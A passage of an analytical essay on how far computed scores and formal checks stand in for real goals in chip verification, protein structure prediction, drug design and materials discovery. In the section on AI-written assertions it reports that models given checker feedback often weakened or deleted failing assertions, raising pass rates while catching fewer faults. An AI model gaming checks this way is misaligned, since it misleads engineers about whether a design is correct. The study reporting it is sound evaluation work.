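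Specification problems probably cause a considerable share of redesigns, but the evidence for any particular figure is weak. Siemens' *Part 12*, a post about the 2022 survey, names design errors as the leading cause of functional flaws, and adds that engineers and managers often complain of changing, incorrect and incomplete specifications. For 2024, Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* quotes an executive at Synopsys, another tool vendor, who said the survey attributed 70% of redesigns to design errors caused by changes in the specification. He then described this as somebody misunderstanding the specification, which is a different problem. A faster solver would help redo the proofs quickly after a change, but it would not correct a misunderstanding.

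There are several reasons to be careful with the headline figure:

- If everyone in the first group answered, 5% is only about 16 people. They are also individuals rather than projects, so two of them may have worked on the same chip.
- The sample includes many people who work on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to design.
- The 2024 and 2026 surveys recruited people in the same way, according to Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026), but earlier ones used industry lists. The fall from a historical rate of about 30% is therefore less certain than the recent one. Even the change of method is unclear, since Verification Academy's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) describes the 2024 sample as drawn from industry lists too.
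- A redesign is not always a failure. Semiconductor Engineering reports that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four.

Siemens also benefits commercially if chipmakers believe verification is getting harder. It left its own customer list out of the 2024 sample to reduce bias, but it still wrote the questions and analysed the answers. The fall from 14.4% to 5% is large enough to suggest a real change, though I would not put much weight on its exact size.

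More importantly, the survey measures how often whole chips work, not how often formally verified parts fail. A chip with a flawless proof of its arithmetic still counts as a failure if its power supply is unstable. Clarke reports in *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* that projects using formal verification and other advanced methods had fewer redesigns in 2024, but their teams may have had more money or experience. Chipmakers could provide much better evidence by recording, for each redesign, whether the fault was in a part with a finished proof and whether the specification was wrong. Kaivola and colleagues did this for five bugs.

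### Assertions written by AI

Participants in the 2026 survey said verification takes 49% of the time on a typical chip project, so AI that could write good assertions would be valuable. According to Verification Academy, 82.8% of participants use AI in verification beyond trials, but only 9.0% describe it as broadly integrated into their work.

In *HierSVA*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how well twelve AI models could turn written specifications into assertions. They used 28 pairs of circuit designs, each containing a correct design and a faulty one. Each model received the faulty design and an English description of the correct behaviour, and was told to follow the description. The researchers then checked the model's assertions against both designs. A good set of assertions should hold on the correct design and fail on the faulty one.

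Of the 336 sets of assertions, 211 ran on both designs. Of these, 184 (87%) raised an alarm on the faulty design, but 122 (58%) raised one on the correct design, so at most 89 (42%) were usable as written. GPT-5.5 had the best overall accuracy, but even its assertions raised an alarm on the correct design in 7 of 20 cases. Stronger models have come out since, so these figures probably understate what AI can do now.

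They may also understate how useful the assertions were. A single bad assertion counts against the whole set, but an engineer who investigates a false alarm can remove the assertion that caused it. That takes time, but an assertion that is too weak is more dangerous because it raises no alarm.

In the second part of the study, the models wrote assertions for 342 correct designs. On average, 82.1% of the assertions were provable and not trivially true. But the assertions caught only 70.2% of the faults that the researchers inserted, and the proofs depended on only 36.2% of the logic they could have covered. When five of the models could see the checker's results and try again, all three figures improved on average. However, the models often weakened or deleted failing assertions, which raised the share that passed but sometimes reduced the number of faults caught.

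Kumar and colleagues at the chipmaker Infineon tried to prevent mistakes by giving their AI agents a rulebook. It lists past errors, including an attempt at the req and ack requirement that used the wrong signals, the wrong clock edge and three cycles instead of two. It also puts each requirement into a fixed format that names the signals, the clock edge and the condition. They report that their changes made assertions up to 70% more accurate. This is a useful gain, but the fixed format leaves less for the AI to interpret, so the result is weak evidence of how well it understands ordinary specifications.

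### Scoring a chip's layout

Chip layout is a maximization problem, and it shows how much harder it is to trust a score than a proof. In 2021 Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google described an AI system that learns where to place large blocks, such as memories, on a chip. A full evaluation of each layout would take too long during training, so the system minimizes a proxy cost:

wire length + λ · congestion + γ · density

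Congestion estimates how crowded the wiring will be, density measures how tightly the components are packed, and λ and γ set the weight given to each. Engineers actually care about the speed, power use and area of the finished chip. Google reported that in under six hours the system produced layouts that matched or beat human experts' layouts on such measures.

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tested a reconstruction of the method in 2023 and found that simulated annealing, a much older search technique, often did better. They also found that among layouts with good scores, a lower proxy cost did not reliably mean a better chip after detailed wiring. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher then at Synopsys, published a broader critique of Google's evidence.

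Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in 2024 that the San Diego team had skipped the training on other chips that the original method required, and had used far less computing power. They added that Google had used its layouts in several generations of its own AI chips. These are reasonable objections to the comparison with simulated annealing, but more training would not by itself make the proxy cost a better guide to the finished chip. Google's use of the layouts is stronger evidence that the method has practical value, but it does not show that the proxy is reliable on its own, because engineers run much more detailed checks on a layout before manufacturing it.

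## Protein structure prediction: a scientific problem turned into a scored question

Biologists who wanted to score predictions of protein structure had to check them against measurements, because proteins have no specification like the instruction set that chip engineers can check a design against.

Proteins are chains built from 20 standard amino acids. Most of them fold into a particular three-dimensional shape, which governs what they do in the cell. The question "how do proteins fold?" has several parts: which forces hold the finished shape together, what route the chain takes to reach it, and how to predict the shape from the amino acid sequence. The famous contest is about prediction, which also had the most obvious practical use. Biologists can read a protein's sequence cheaply from DNA, but measuring its shape takes months to years and may cost $100,000 or more (Hill and Stein, 2026,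 *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*).

### A contest with hidden answers

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has taken place every two years since 1994. Laboratories tell the organizers about protein structures they have measured or are about to measure but have not published, so competitors cannot look up the answers. The organizers release the amino-acid sequences, competitors send back predicted coordinates for the atoms, and independent assessors compare these with the measured structures.

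The main score is called GDT_TS. A program lays the predicted structure over the measured one as closely as it can, then works out what percentage of the amino acids lie within a given distance of their measured positions. Writing P₁ for the percentage within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre), P₂ for the percentage within 2, and so on:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

A prediction with 60% of its amino acids within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 96% within 4 and all of them within 8 scores 84. Assessors had long treated a score of 90 as equivalent to an experimental result. The score uses the position of only one carbon atom in each amino acid, so even a very high one doesn't guarantee that the side chains, which often determine what a protein can bind, are in the right place.

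Hill and Stein report that the winning teams' average scores rarely exceeded 40 through 2016. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020. CASP's founder, John Moult, said that "in some sense" the problem was solved. DeepMind put the first 365,000 predictions online in July 2021, and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* now holds more than 260 million.

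By 2024, predictions of the overall shape of single proteins had little room to improve. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that competitors that year predicted the correct fold for every target. Complexes, in which several proteins bind together, are harder to predict. Accuracy on them rose sharply in 2022, but according to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, even the leading teams of 2024 predicted only slightly more than half of the targets to high accuracy. On their page for the latest round, CASP (2026), the organizers say the 2024 results suggest a "performance plateau".

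The 2026 results came out at the end of November. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, describes a team from Nankai University and the supercomputing centre in Tianjin that came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team ran several prediction engines side by side and selected the best candidates. The report is based on the winners' account and gives ranks rather than accuracies, so it doesn't show whether the plateau has ended. DeepMind had already split up the AlphaFold team by August, when Randolph wrote in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that the system had largely accomplished its original task.

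### How closed the question was

CASP's question is not strictly a closed formal question. Its text contains a sequence but no physics and no facts about other proteins, so the solver has to supply those. Checking the answer also requires a measured structure, which the organizers have but someone who looks up a prediction in the database usually does not.

AlphaFold 2 therefore estimates its own accuracy for each amino acid on a scale from 0 to 100. These estimates are a good guide on average, but some confident predictions are wrong. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2024) compared predictions with X-ray measurements and found that about 10% of the positions in very-high-confidence regions were off by more than 2 ångströms. That is about twice the share they found when comparing two measurements of the same protein in different crystals.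 So the evaluation gap is small for the hundred or so targets in each contest, but it returns when people use predictions for proteins that nobody has measured.

The question has a closed version based on physics. The biochemist Christian Anfinsen proposed that a protein normally settles into the shape with the lowest free energy. One could write a formula E(x) for the energy of the chain when its atoms have coordinates x, and ask for the x that minimizes E(x). A computer can calculate the energy of any candidate shape without lab experiments, although showing that no other shape has a lower energy may be very hard.

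Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, identify two obstacles to this approach. The first is the difficulty of the search. With only three possible positions for each amino acid, a chain of 100 would have more than 10⁴⁷ shapes. Trying 10¹³ per second would take over 10³⁴ seconds, far longer than the age of the universe. Real proteins fold much faster, so they do not try every shape, but there may be no shortcut that works for all sequences. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the lowest-energy shape is NP-hard even in a toy model where the chain sits on a cubic grid, there are only two kinds of amino acid, and the energy depends on how many water-avoiding ones are next to each other. Proteins that evolved to fold reliably may be among the easier cases.

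The second obstacle is that no available formula is accurate enough to pick out the right shape from the many wrong ones that score almost as well. If P equaled NP and the algorithms were fast in practice, the search would become easy, but it would find the shape with the lowest energy according to the formula, which might not be the protein's real shape. A more exact treatment of the physics could in principle narrow this model gap, but the calculations for a whole protein surrounded by water are enormous.

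AlphaFold 2 got around both obstacles by learning from data. DeepMind trained it on measured structures, on the sequences of related proteins from many organisms, and on some of its own most confident predictions. The related sequences help because positions that tend to change together across species are probably close together in the folded chain. If two amino acids touch, a mutation that makes one larger may do less harm when the other becomes smaller.

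Most of the cost was in measuring protein structures. Laboratories have published about 130,000 distinct structures since the 1970s, which at $100,000 each would come to $13 billion. In *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, couteiral estimates that the computing needed to train AlphaFold 2 would cost about $80,000 at 2026 prices. That estimate leaves out salaries and failed attempts, but the difference is still very large.

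This fits the fourth condition that Krentsel and colleagues list for narrow gaps, a faithful model learnable from available data. The remaining failures fit it too, because they occur where relevant data is scarce. CASP's list of weak spots includes viral and parasite proteins with few known relatives, RNA molecules unlike any that laboratories have measured, and antibodies bound to their targets. The body develops new antibodies within weeks, so sequences from other species offer few clues about how they bind.

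### What a single structure leaves out

Many proteins work by moving, and some have two or more stable shapes. Chakravarty, Lee and Porter (2024) write that AlphaFold often predicts alternative folds inaccurately or with low confidence, and sometimes does not predict them at all. Some stretches of protein have no fixed shape, so no single set of coordinates could be correct for them.

Newer systems produce sets of shapes. Microsoft's BioEmu, published in 2025, generates many shapes for a protein in roughly the proportions in which they should occur. Its developers trained it on physical simulations and stability measurements as well as structures. Experiment-guided AlphaFold, another approach described by AIhub, uses laboratory data on a particular protein to steer the prediction.

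CASP now also scores sets of shapes. If laboratories have measured a few distinct shapes precisely, the assessors can compare structures in the usual way. Otherwise, they calculate what measurements the submitted set would produce and compare those with the real ones. This test is weaker because different sets of shapes can produce the same measurements.

Structure prediction has helped much less with understanding the folding pathway. AlphaFold 2 refines its coordinates in stages, but DeepMind did not train those stages to match the order in which a real chain folds. BioEmu can estimate how often a protein is folded or unfolded, but it doesn't follow the chain as it changes between those states. Researchers still rely mainly on simulations and experiments to study that change. If the original problem was to understand how folding happens, only a small share of the value has survived.

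Results are more mixed for proteins bound to other molecules. Terwilliger and colleagues note that AlphaFold 2's predictions do not account for small molecules that bind to a protein, chemical changes to the protein, or the protein's surroundings. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, can include DNA, RNA and small molecules, and most teams in that year's contest built on it or on the version of AlphaFold 2 for complexes. But CASP calls immune complexes a "major failure area" for current methods, and says that predictions of proteins bound to drug-like molecules often fall short of experimental accuracy.

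Mohnen and Gans argue that protein motion and complexes, unlike the folding problem, have "no clean computational statement". CASP's newer categories suggest that people can write at least partial statements of these problems. But someone has to choose which partners and conditions to include, and a cell contains thousands of candidates.

A protein's function is furthest from what the original score measures. In CAFA, a separate contest whose sixth round opened in 2025, competitors give proteins standard labels, such as the type of reaction they speed up. The organizers check the labels against experimental findings that appear after the deadline. They can therefore check part of the question of function, but a biologist who has a correct label may still not know what the protein does in a particular disease.

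### Effects on research

If a lack of protein structures had been limiting biologists' research, millions of free predictions should have changed the research they did next. Several groups have looked for such a change.

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, used citations to identify researchers and laboratories that built on AlphaFold 2, then compared them with others in structural biology. Those who built on it submitted 45% to 49% more experimental structures, but researchers published only 2.5% more papers and laboratories 5.1% more. These are associations rather than proven effects, because productive scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools and a citation doesn't prove that someone used AlphaFold. Google DeepMind supported the study, although Innovation Growth Lab, which carried it out, states that it kept full control of the analysis.

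Researchers who adopt the tool may differ from those who don't, so Hill and Stein compared proteins instead of people. About 8% of the proteins they studied already had a measured structure in July 2021, so the predictions added little for those. The rest gained structural information all at once. Hill and Stein tracked papers published on 546,646 proteins between 2017 and 2024, excluding papers that reported structures. Research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to the others, and by 35% to 40% in 2024 alone.

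These percentages start from a low base, because the solved proteins had previously attracted 9 to 18 times as many papers on average. When Hill and Stein also counted a protein as solved if a fairly similar one had a measured structure, the estimates fell to between 7% and 17%. Still, the two groups had followed similar trends before the release, and papers on unsolved proteins were more likely to cite AlphaFold afterwards. This is good evidence that the predictions led biologists to study neglected proteins.

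The number of new experimental structures did not fall after AlphaFold 2's release. One reason is that predictions make some experiments easier. X-ray crystallography produces a pattern of scattered X-rays, and researchers can reconstruct the protein from it more easily if they start from a similar structure, such as a predicted one. Before the release, researchers used this shortcut for just under 50% of new structures that resembled nothing already measured. That share rose by 21 percentage points afterward.

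It is less clear whether experimenters also became more adventurous. In *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) found that the share of novel proteins among newly measured structures had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year and stopped falling after the release. By late 2024 the share was 4.4 percentage points higher than if the old trend had continued.

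Mohnen and Gans reached a gloomier conclusion by comparing proteins by how much of each AlphaFold 2 predicts confidently. They estimate that confident prediction of a whole protein raised the rate of new structures by 41% and the rate of follow-up structures of proteins already measured in laboratories by 64%. First structures of unsolved proteins did not increase, and structures with new folds became less common.

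Different definitions may explain part of the disagreement. Sun and colleagues group proteins whose sequences match by at least 70%, and count a structure as novel if nobody had worked on its group before. Mohnen and Gans measure the distance to the nearest solved relative. A protein that shares half its sequence with a solved one could therefore count as novel in the first study but as close to a solved protein in the second. Sun and colleagues also assume that the old trend would have continued in a straight line, though the change was concentrated where they would expect it, among papers citing AlphaFold and proteins with confident predictions.

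### Where structure was the scarce step

The lack of a structure held up crystallographers who had no similar protein to start from and biologists who needed an idea about a little-studied protein. Hill and Stein describe the work of Andrea Pauli's laboratory, which was trying to find out how sperm recognize Bouncer, a protein on zebrafish eggs. A predicted structure of another protein, Tmem81, which had no known role in reproduction, led the team to suspect that it formed a complex with two other sperm proteins, and experiments supported the idea. The prediction was valuable because the laboratory already had a good question and a way to test the answer.

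A lack of known protein structures does not seem to have been the main obstacle in early drug research. Hill and Stein counted published tests of whether small molecules bind to particular proteins, and found no significant shift by 2024 towards proteins whose structures had been newly predicted. Their estimate is imprecise, and companies keep many of these tests private. But they suggest, plausibly, that before testing molecules, researchers need evidence that a protein matters in a disease, which usually takes experiments in cells and animals. Papers linking the proteins with newly predicted structures to disease had increased considerably by 2024, so some of that evidence may be coming.

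A protein's general structure was also not enough for people who needed its exact structure under particular conditions. AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project's *What Was AlphaFold?*, a newsletter very critical of the AI industry, quotes a survey from a later draft of Hill and Stein's paper. The researchers asked structural biologists whether they trusted predictions enough to skip experimental validation. 6% said always or most of the time, while 71% said never or usually not. Some may be reluctant to give up work they are good at, as Hill and Stein acknowledge. But a biologist who wants to see how a protein changes shape when a drug binds to it often has good reason to measure the structure experimentally.

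## Drug design: when a computed score stands in for a patient's benefit

Drug designers want a protein's structure mainly to find small molecules that bind to the protein and change what it does. They can turn this search into something close to a closed formal question: given the positions of the protein's atoms, a list of molecules and a scoring program, find the molecule with the best score. Anyone can check a score by rerunning the program. But the score is a proxy for a benefit to patients that appears years later, if at all.

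### From schizophrenia to a docking score

*Structure based discovery of antipsychotic-like TAAR1 agonists* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for new schizophrenia drugs that involved several decisions before any computation could start.

The team had to choose a target, the protein the drug should act on. They chose TAAR1, a receptor that influences dopamine and serotonin signalling in the brain. That choice assumes that activating TAAR1 helps patients. This is uncertain, and no calculation about the receptor's atoms could establish it. Ulotaront, a potent drug that activates the receptor, did well in early studies but missed its main goals in Phase 3 trials. Its developers pointed to an unusually strong placebo response, so the failure doesn't prove the target is wrong.

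Receptors change shape, so the team also had to choose which shape to use. They used a measured structure of TAAR1 in its active form and the pocket where a known drug binds. These choices leave out molecules that would bind elsewhere or to another shape. Their list contained 65 million small, positively charged molecules.

The score came from docking, in which a program tries each molecule in many positions inside the pocket. The score combines the attraction between charges, the closeness of the fit and the energy needed to pull the molecule out of water. It doesn't measure whether the body absorbs the molecule, how fast the liver breaks it down or whether it damages the heart. It also doesn't account for differences between patients, although existing schizophrenia drugs work much better for some people than for others.

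The docking took less than two days on 1,000 processor cores. The researchers then removed molecules that resembled known drugs, inspected 2,462 of the rest and ordered 66, of which the supplier made 55. Fourteen activated TAAR1, a hit rate of 25%. After further chemistry, the best molecule was very potent, reaching half its full effect at 1.5 nanomolar. Three of the improved molecules entered the brains of mice and restored a startle response that amphetamine disrupts. That response is itself a proxy for benefit to patients, since mice don't have schizophrenia.

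### The value of an imperfect score

A simple model shows how much a proxy of this kind can be worth. Let B be a candidate's true benefit and S its score, each measured in standard deviations from the average candidate. If B and S are jointly normal with correlation r, then

B = rS + √(1 − r²) · Z

where Z is a standard normal variable independent of S. Suppose a designer scores N candidates and picks the one with the highest S. The choice depends only on S, so Z still averages zero for the chosen candidate. Writing m(N) for the expected maximum of N independent standard normals, we get

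expected benefit = r · m(N)

A perfect score would have r = 1 and yield m(N). The surviving share is therefore r, whatever the size of the list.

| Correlation r | 1,000 candidates, m = 3.24 | 1,000,000 candidates, m = 4.86 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 1.46 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 2.43 |

A designer whose score has a correlation of 0.5 with benefit does better with a thousand candidates than one whose score has a correlation of 0.3 does with a million. The second designer would need about 17 million candidates to catch up, because the benefit is proportional to the correlation, while the highest score grows only roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates.

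This share compares the chosen molecule with the best one on the same list. If the target is wrong, the list may contain nothing that helps anyone. The model also treats every gain in benefit as equally valuable, whereas a real drug has to be good enough for regulators to approve.

*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) uses a similar model with such a threshold. Scannell and Bosley call the correlation between a test and the later outcome its predictive validity, and calculate the fraction of passing candidates that are truly good. When good candidates are rare (1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000), raising the correlation by 0.1 often helps more than screening ten times as many molecules. If the correlation is very low, extra screening achieves almost nothing. Adding mediocre tests is also a poor remedy. In one of their examples, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 finds one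 good candidate per 14 screened, while three successive tests with correlations of 0.6 find one per 70.

Scannell and Bosley wanted to explain why the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, even though research tools became much faster. During the 1980s and 1990s, the number of molecules a chemist could make in a year grew about 800-fold. They hypothesize that once a good animal test has led to effective drugs for a disease, companies move on to diseases with worse tests, so the average correlation between test results and patients' outcomes falls. Their mathematical model shows that a small fall could cancel the gains in speed, but it does not show that this happened.

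Large searches can still be useful. In *DrugGym*, a simulation of drug-discovery programs, scoring 20 molecules for every one made raised the success rate from 7% to 73% on a budget of 200 molecules. The formula also gives its largest gains early, with m(20) already at 1.87, more than a third of the value for a million candidates.

### When harder search finds the errors

The formula assumes that the score's errors are normally distributed. If very large errors are more common than a normal distribution predicts, searching harder can erase the gains that a modest search would have made.

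*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) gives a precise version. Let the score be V + X, where V is the true value and X is an independent error. Suppose V has a finite mean and X has a much heavier tail, so that enormous errors are far more likely than enormous values. Then, as the required score t rises without limit,

E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V]

When errors are heavy-tailed, candidates with extreme scores are on average no better than candidates picked at random, because an extreme score usually comes from one huge error, which gives no information about V. With normal errors, a very high score usually reflects some real value and some luck.

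A made-up docking program shows how this could happen. Its scores have a correlation of 0.3 with benefit, except that a bug gives 1 molecule in 10,000 a score of 20 regardless of its benefit. A search of 1,000 molecules will probably include none of these, so the expected benefit of the top-scoring molecule falls only from 0.97 to about 0.88. A search of a million will include about a hundred, so the top-scoring molecule is almost certainly one of them and its expected benefit is zero. The bug would be hard to notice from the correlation, which drops only from 0.30 to 0.29.

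Real docking has not collapsed in this way, at least when success means binding to the protein. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) re-examined three searches of between 138 million and 1.7 billion molecules. For most of the targets, the share of tested molecules that bound to the protein levelled off at 40% to 50% among those with the best scores, so within that group a better score no longer meant a higher chance of binding.

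### Docking to predicted structures

AlphaFold 2 supplied structures for thousands of possible drug targets that nobody had measured. Studies disagree about how useful these are for docking.

Karelina, Noh and Dror (2023), in *How accurately can one predict drug binding modes using AlphaFold models?*, tested models of G-protein-coupled receptors, the largest family of drug targets. Binding pockets were much more accurate in AlphaFold 2 models than in older ones, with a typical error of 1.3 ångströms compared with 3.3. Yet docking placed 15% of drug-like molecules correctly in the AlphaFold models, not significantly better than the 9% in the older models. It placed 44% correctly in measured structures of the same proteins with other molecules bound. A small error in a side chain can block the correct position even when the pocket is accurate overall.

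In 2024, Lyu, Kapolka and colleagues got a much better result by searching for new molecules (*AlphaFold2 structures guide prospective ligand discovery*). They docked hundreds of millions of molecules or more to two receptors, σ₂ and serotonin 2A, then had the promising ones made and tested. For σ₂, 54% of the molecules chosen with the AlphaFold model worked, compared with 51% of those chosen with the measured structure. For serotonin 2A, the figures were 26% and 23%.

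Karelina and colleagues tested whether docking could reproduce the positions of known molecules, while Lyu and colleagues used it to find new ones. A measured structure partly reflects whichever molecule was bound when researchers measured it. Lyu and colleagues saw the same effect when they docked 138 molecules from an earlier σ₂ search to the AlphaFold model, and all of them dropped out of the top 300,000. But docking to the model led to a different set of molecules that worked about as often, so a structure can do badly on known molecules and still help people find new ones. This may not hold for every protein, because Lyu and colleagues picked two receptors whose predicted pockets were open and found several others whose pockets looked too cramped.

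Even a hit rate can mislead, and TAAR1 is an example. *AlphaFold accelerated discovery of psychotropic agonists targeting the trace amine–associated receptor 1* reports that 60% of the molecules chosen with AlphaFold models were active, compared with the 25% that Huang and colleagues got from a measured structure. The AlphaFold pocket was smaller, which favoured the compact molecules that activate this receptor but left chemists little room to add atoms. The best molecule from that search began at 35 nanomolar and hardly improved, while Huang and colleagues reached 1.5 nanomolar. They suspect that choosing a model by how well it ranks known drugs, as many groups do (including their own), can produce more initial hits but make them harder to improve.

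Docking can fail because of its scoring, even when the protein structure is accurate. *Benchmarking AlphaFold‐enabled molecular docking predictions for antibiotic discovery* measured how well docking could separate antibiotics that act on certain bacterial proteins from those that do not. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, docking reached 0.48 with predicted structures and 0.46 with measured ones. The scoring was the main limit for these proteins, so a perfect structure would not have helped.

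### Can better models raise the correlation?

Optimists reasonably reply that r in the formula is not a constant and that AI can raise it, but the early evidence was discouraging. *PoseBusters* (Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane, 2023) tested five deep-learning programs that predict a molecule's pose, meaning its position and shape in the pocket. The programs' developers had all claimed better results than ordinary docking, counting a pose as correct if its atoms were on average within 2 ångströms of the measured positions. When *PoseBusters* added physical checks, such as whether bonds had reasonable lengths and whether the molecule overlapped the protein, none of the five beat the older programs. The usual test had not needed such checks while docking programs had physical rules built in. It became an unreliable proxy when it was applied to programs that did not enforce those rules.

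The next generation of programs, called co-folding methods, predicts the protein and the bound molecule together. They include AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and the Boltz series. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, tested four of them on 2,600 complexes published after the programs' training data ended. Around 70% of the otherwise accurate poses were physically valid. A version called Boltz-1x fixed most of the invalid ones by steering its predictions with simple physical rules. A more serious problem remained, as accuracy fell steadily when complexes were less like the training examples. Two more years of training data did not help Boltz-2 with unfamiliar cases.

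Kim and colleagues found more encouraging results for Mac1, a coronavirus protein. They tested predictions against 489 good unpublished structures of it with different molecules bound. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 got about 70% of the poses right, Boltz-2 53% and docking 40%. Accuracy did not depend on how closely a molecule resembled earlier ones. Škrinjar and colleagues measured familiarity by the pose and the pocket as well as the molecule, so their finding does not necessarily conflict with this one. Up to 326 of the laboratory's earlier Mac1 molecules were already in public databases, and most of the new ones were variations on four basic patterns, so many of the poses were probably familiar even for unfamiliar molecules.

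Kim and colleagues also directly measured how well each score correlated with potency, using 202 of the molecules. The correlation was 0.6 for Boltz-2's predicted potency, 0.31 for AlphaFold 3's confidence and 0.23 for the docking score (ignoring the sign, since lower energies are better). If potency were all that mattered, moving from docking to Boltz-2 would raise the surviving share from 23% to 60%.

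The advantage mostly disappeared on more varied molecules. The table shows how often each method ranks a random active molecule above a random inactive one, for three sets of molecules from earlier docking searches. Random guessing would do this 50% of the time.

| Target | Molecules tested | Docking | Boltz-2 | AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ₂ receptor | 506 | 78.8% | 83.8% | 56.1% |
| AmpC, a bacterial enzyme | 1,293 | 76.5% | 68.1% | 60.5% |
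| Dopamine D4 receptor | 541 | about 71% | about 71% | 46.4% |

Docking is also about ten thousand times faster. But it had helped choose these molecules, which Kim and colleagues think gave it an advantage. They conclude that docking may be better for finding a first molecule and co-folding for improving it. *From Benchmark to Bench* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It compared Boltz-2's predictions with those of a model based on known active molecules, and the two agreed for only one of four targets.

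So AI has raised the correlation with potency, especially for molecules similar to known ones. But patients need a benefit, and potency is only one step towards it. If a score is related to benefit only through potency, then under the same normal model the correlations multiply:

r(score, benefit) = r(score, potency) × r(potency, benefit)

Nobody knows the last term, but suppose it is 0.3. Docking would then have a correlation of about 0.07 with benefit, and Boltz-2 would have 0.18. That is a large improvement, but even a perfect prediction of potency could not exceed 0.3. A higher correlation requires better knowledge of the disease and of what else the molecule does in the body.

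### Why drugs fail in patients

Clinical trials show which of these problems matter most. Phase 1 trials mainly test safety and dosage in small groups, Phase 2 trials look for signs of benefit, and Phase 3 trials test the benefit in larger groups. Richard Harrison's 2016 review of Phase 2 and 3 failures found that, among those with a reported reason, 52% were due to lack of efficacy and 24% to safety. A drug can lack efficacy because it binds poorly or never reaches the right tissue, but it can also reach its target and act on it as intended without affecting the disease.

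The choice of target often rests on weak evidence. *Managing risks in drug discovery* describes how industry researchers tried to repeat 53 landmark cancer studies and could reproduce the main findings of only six. The reliability of animal tests also varies by disease. In 2008, *Risk in CNS drug discovery* described the animal models for Alzheimer's disease as poor predictors of what would work in people, and those for Parkinson's disease as relatively good. The same docking score could therefore be worth much more for one disease than for another.

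One way to choose better targets is to use human genetics. Minikel and colleagues estimated in 2024 that drugs whose targets have genetic support are 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without it. Choosing targets this way raises the part of the correlation that docking cannot affect, but it depends on data about people.

The record of AI-discovered drugs fits this picture so far. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) counted those that had finished trials by the end of 2023. In Phase 1, 21 of 24 (88%) succeeded, compared with an industry average of 52% for 2011 to 2020. In Phase 2, 4 of 10 succeeded, compared with an average of 29%. One would expect this pattern if AI had become good at designing safe, well-absorbed molecules but was not much better at choosing targets. But with only ten drugs, the true Phase 2 rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 69%. The count also includes old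 drugs that AI matched to new diseases, which should do well in Phase 1 because people have taken them before.

### Rentosertib

Rentosertib has gone further than most AI-designed drugs. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. The company took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate for further development, considerably less than usual.

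In a Phase 2a trial published in 2025, 71 patients in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 in those on placebo. This is promising, but each of these groups had fewer than 20 people and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Some patients stopped treatment because of liver problems or diarrhoea, which a score for binding to TNIK would not have predicted.

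Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had dosed the first patient in what it calls the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The trial will enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China and compare the drug with a placebo for 52 weeks, according to 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026), a report on the company's stock-exchange notice. The main measure is the yearly decline in forced vital capacity, and an important secondary measure is the time until the disease first gets worse.

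Lung capacity is also a proxy, though a far better one than a docking score. Regilators have approved earlier drugs for this disease largely because they slowed the decline in lung capacity. But patients also care about how long they live and how breathless they feel, and a 52-week trial of 320 people may be too small to show a difference in survival.

Even a clear success would only partly support the use of closed formal questions. Insilico's software chose TNIK using patient data and published research, context about the world that a confined solver lacks. If people had supplied the target, such a solver could have helped with the chemistry, but they would still have needed the trials to find out whether TNIK was worth targeting.

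## Materials: predicted crystals and things that can be made

A chemist can often test a predicted crystal within weeks by heating the ingredients together and checking what forms, whereas drug designers may wait ten years to learn whether a compound with a good score works. Materials research therefore shows more directly how often the answer to a formal question is right in the laboratory.

The question starts from a composition, such as one atom of zirconium and one of silicon for every five of platinum. The solver has to find an arrangement of those atoms whose energy is low enough that the crystal could not lower it further by separating into other substances. Researchers usually calculate the energy with density functional theory (DFT), which uses the density of the crystal's electrons rather than following each electron separately. One part of the calculation, the functional, is an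 approximation, and researchers can choose among several versions of it.

### The convex hull

Take two elements, A and B, and count the energy of each pure element as zero. Suppose a known compound, AB, has an energy of −400 meV per atom (an meV is a thousandth of an electronvolt). Someone now proposes a crystal of A₃B. The same atoms could instead form pure A and AB:

A₃B → 2A + AB

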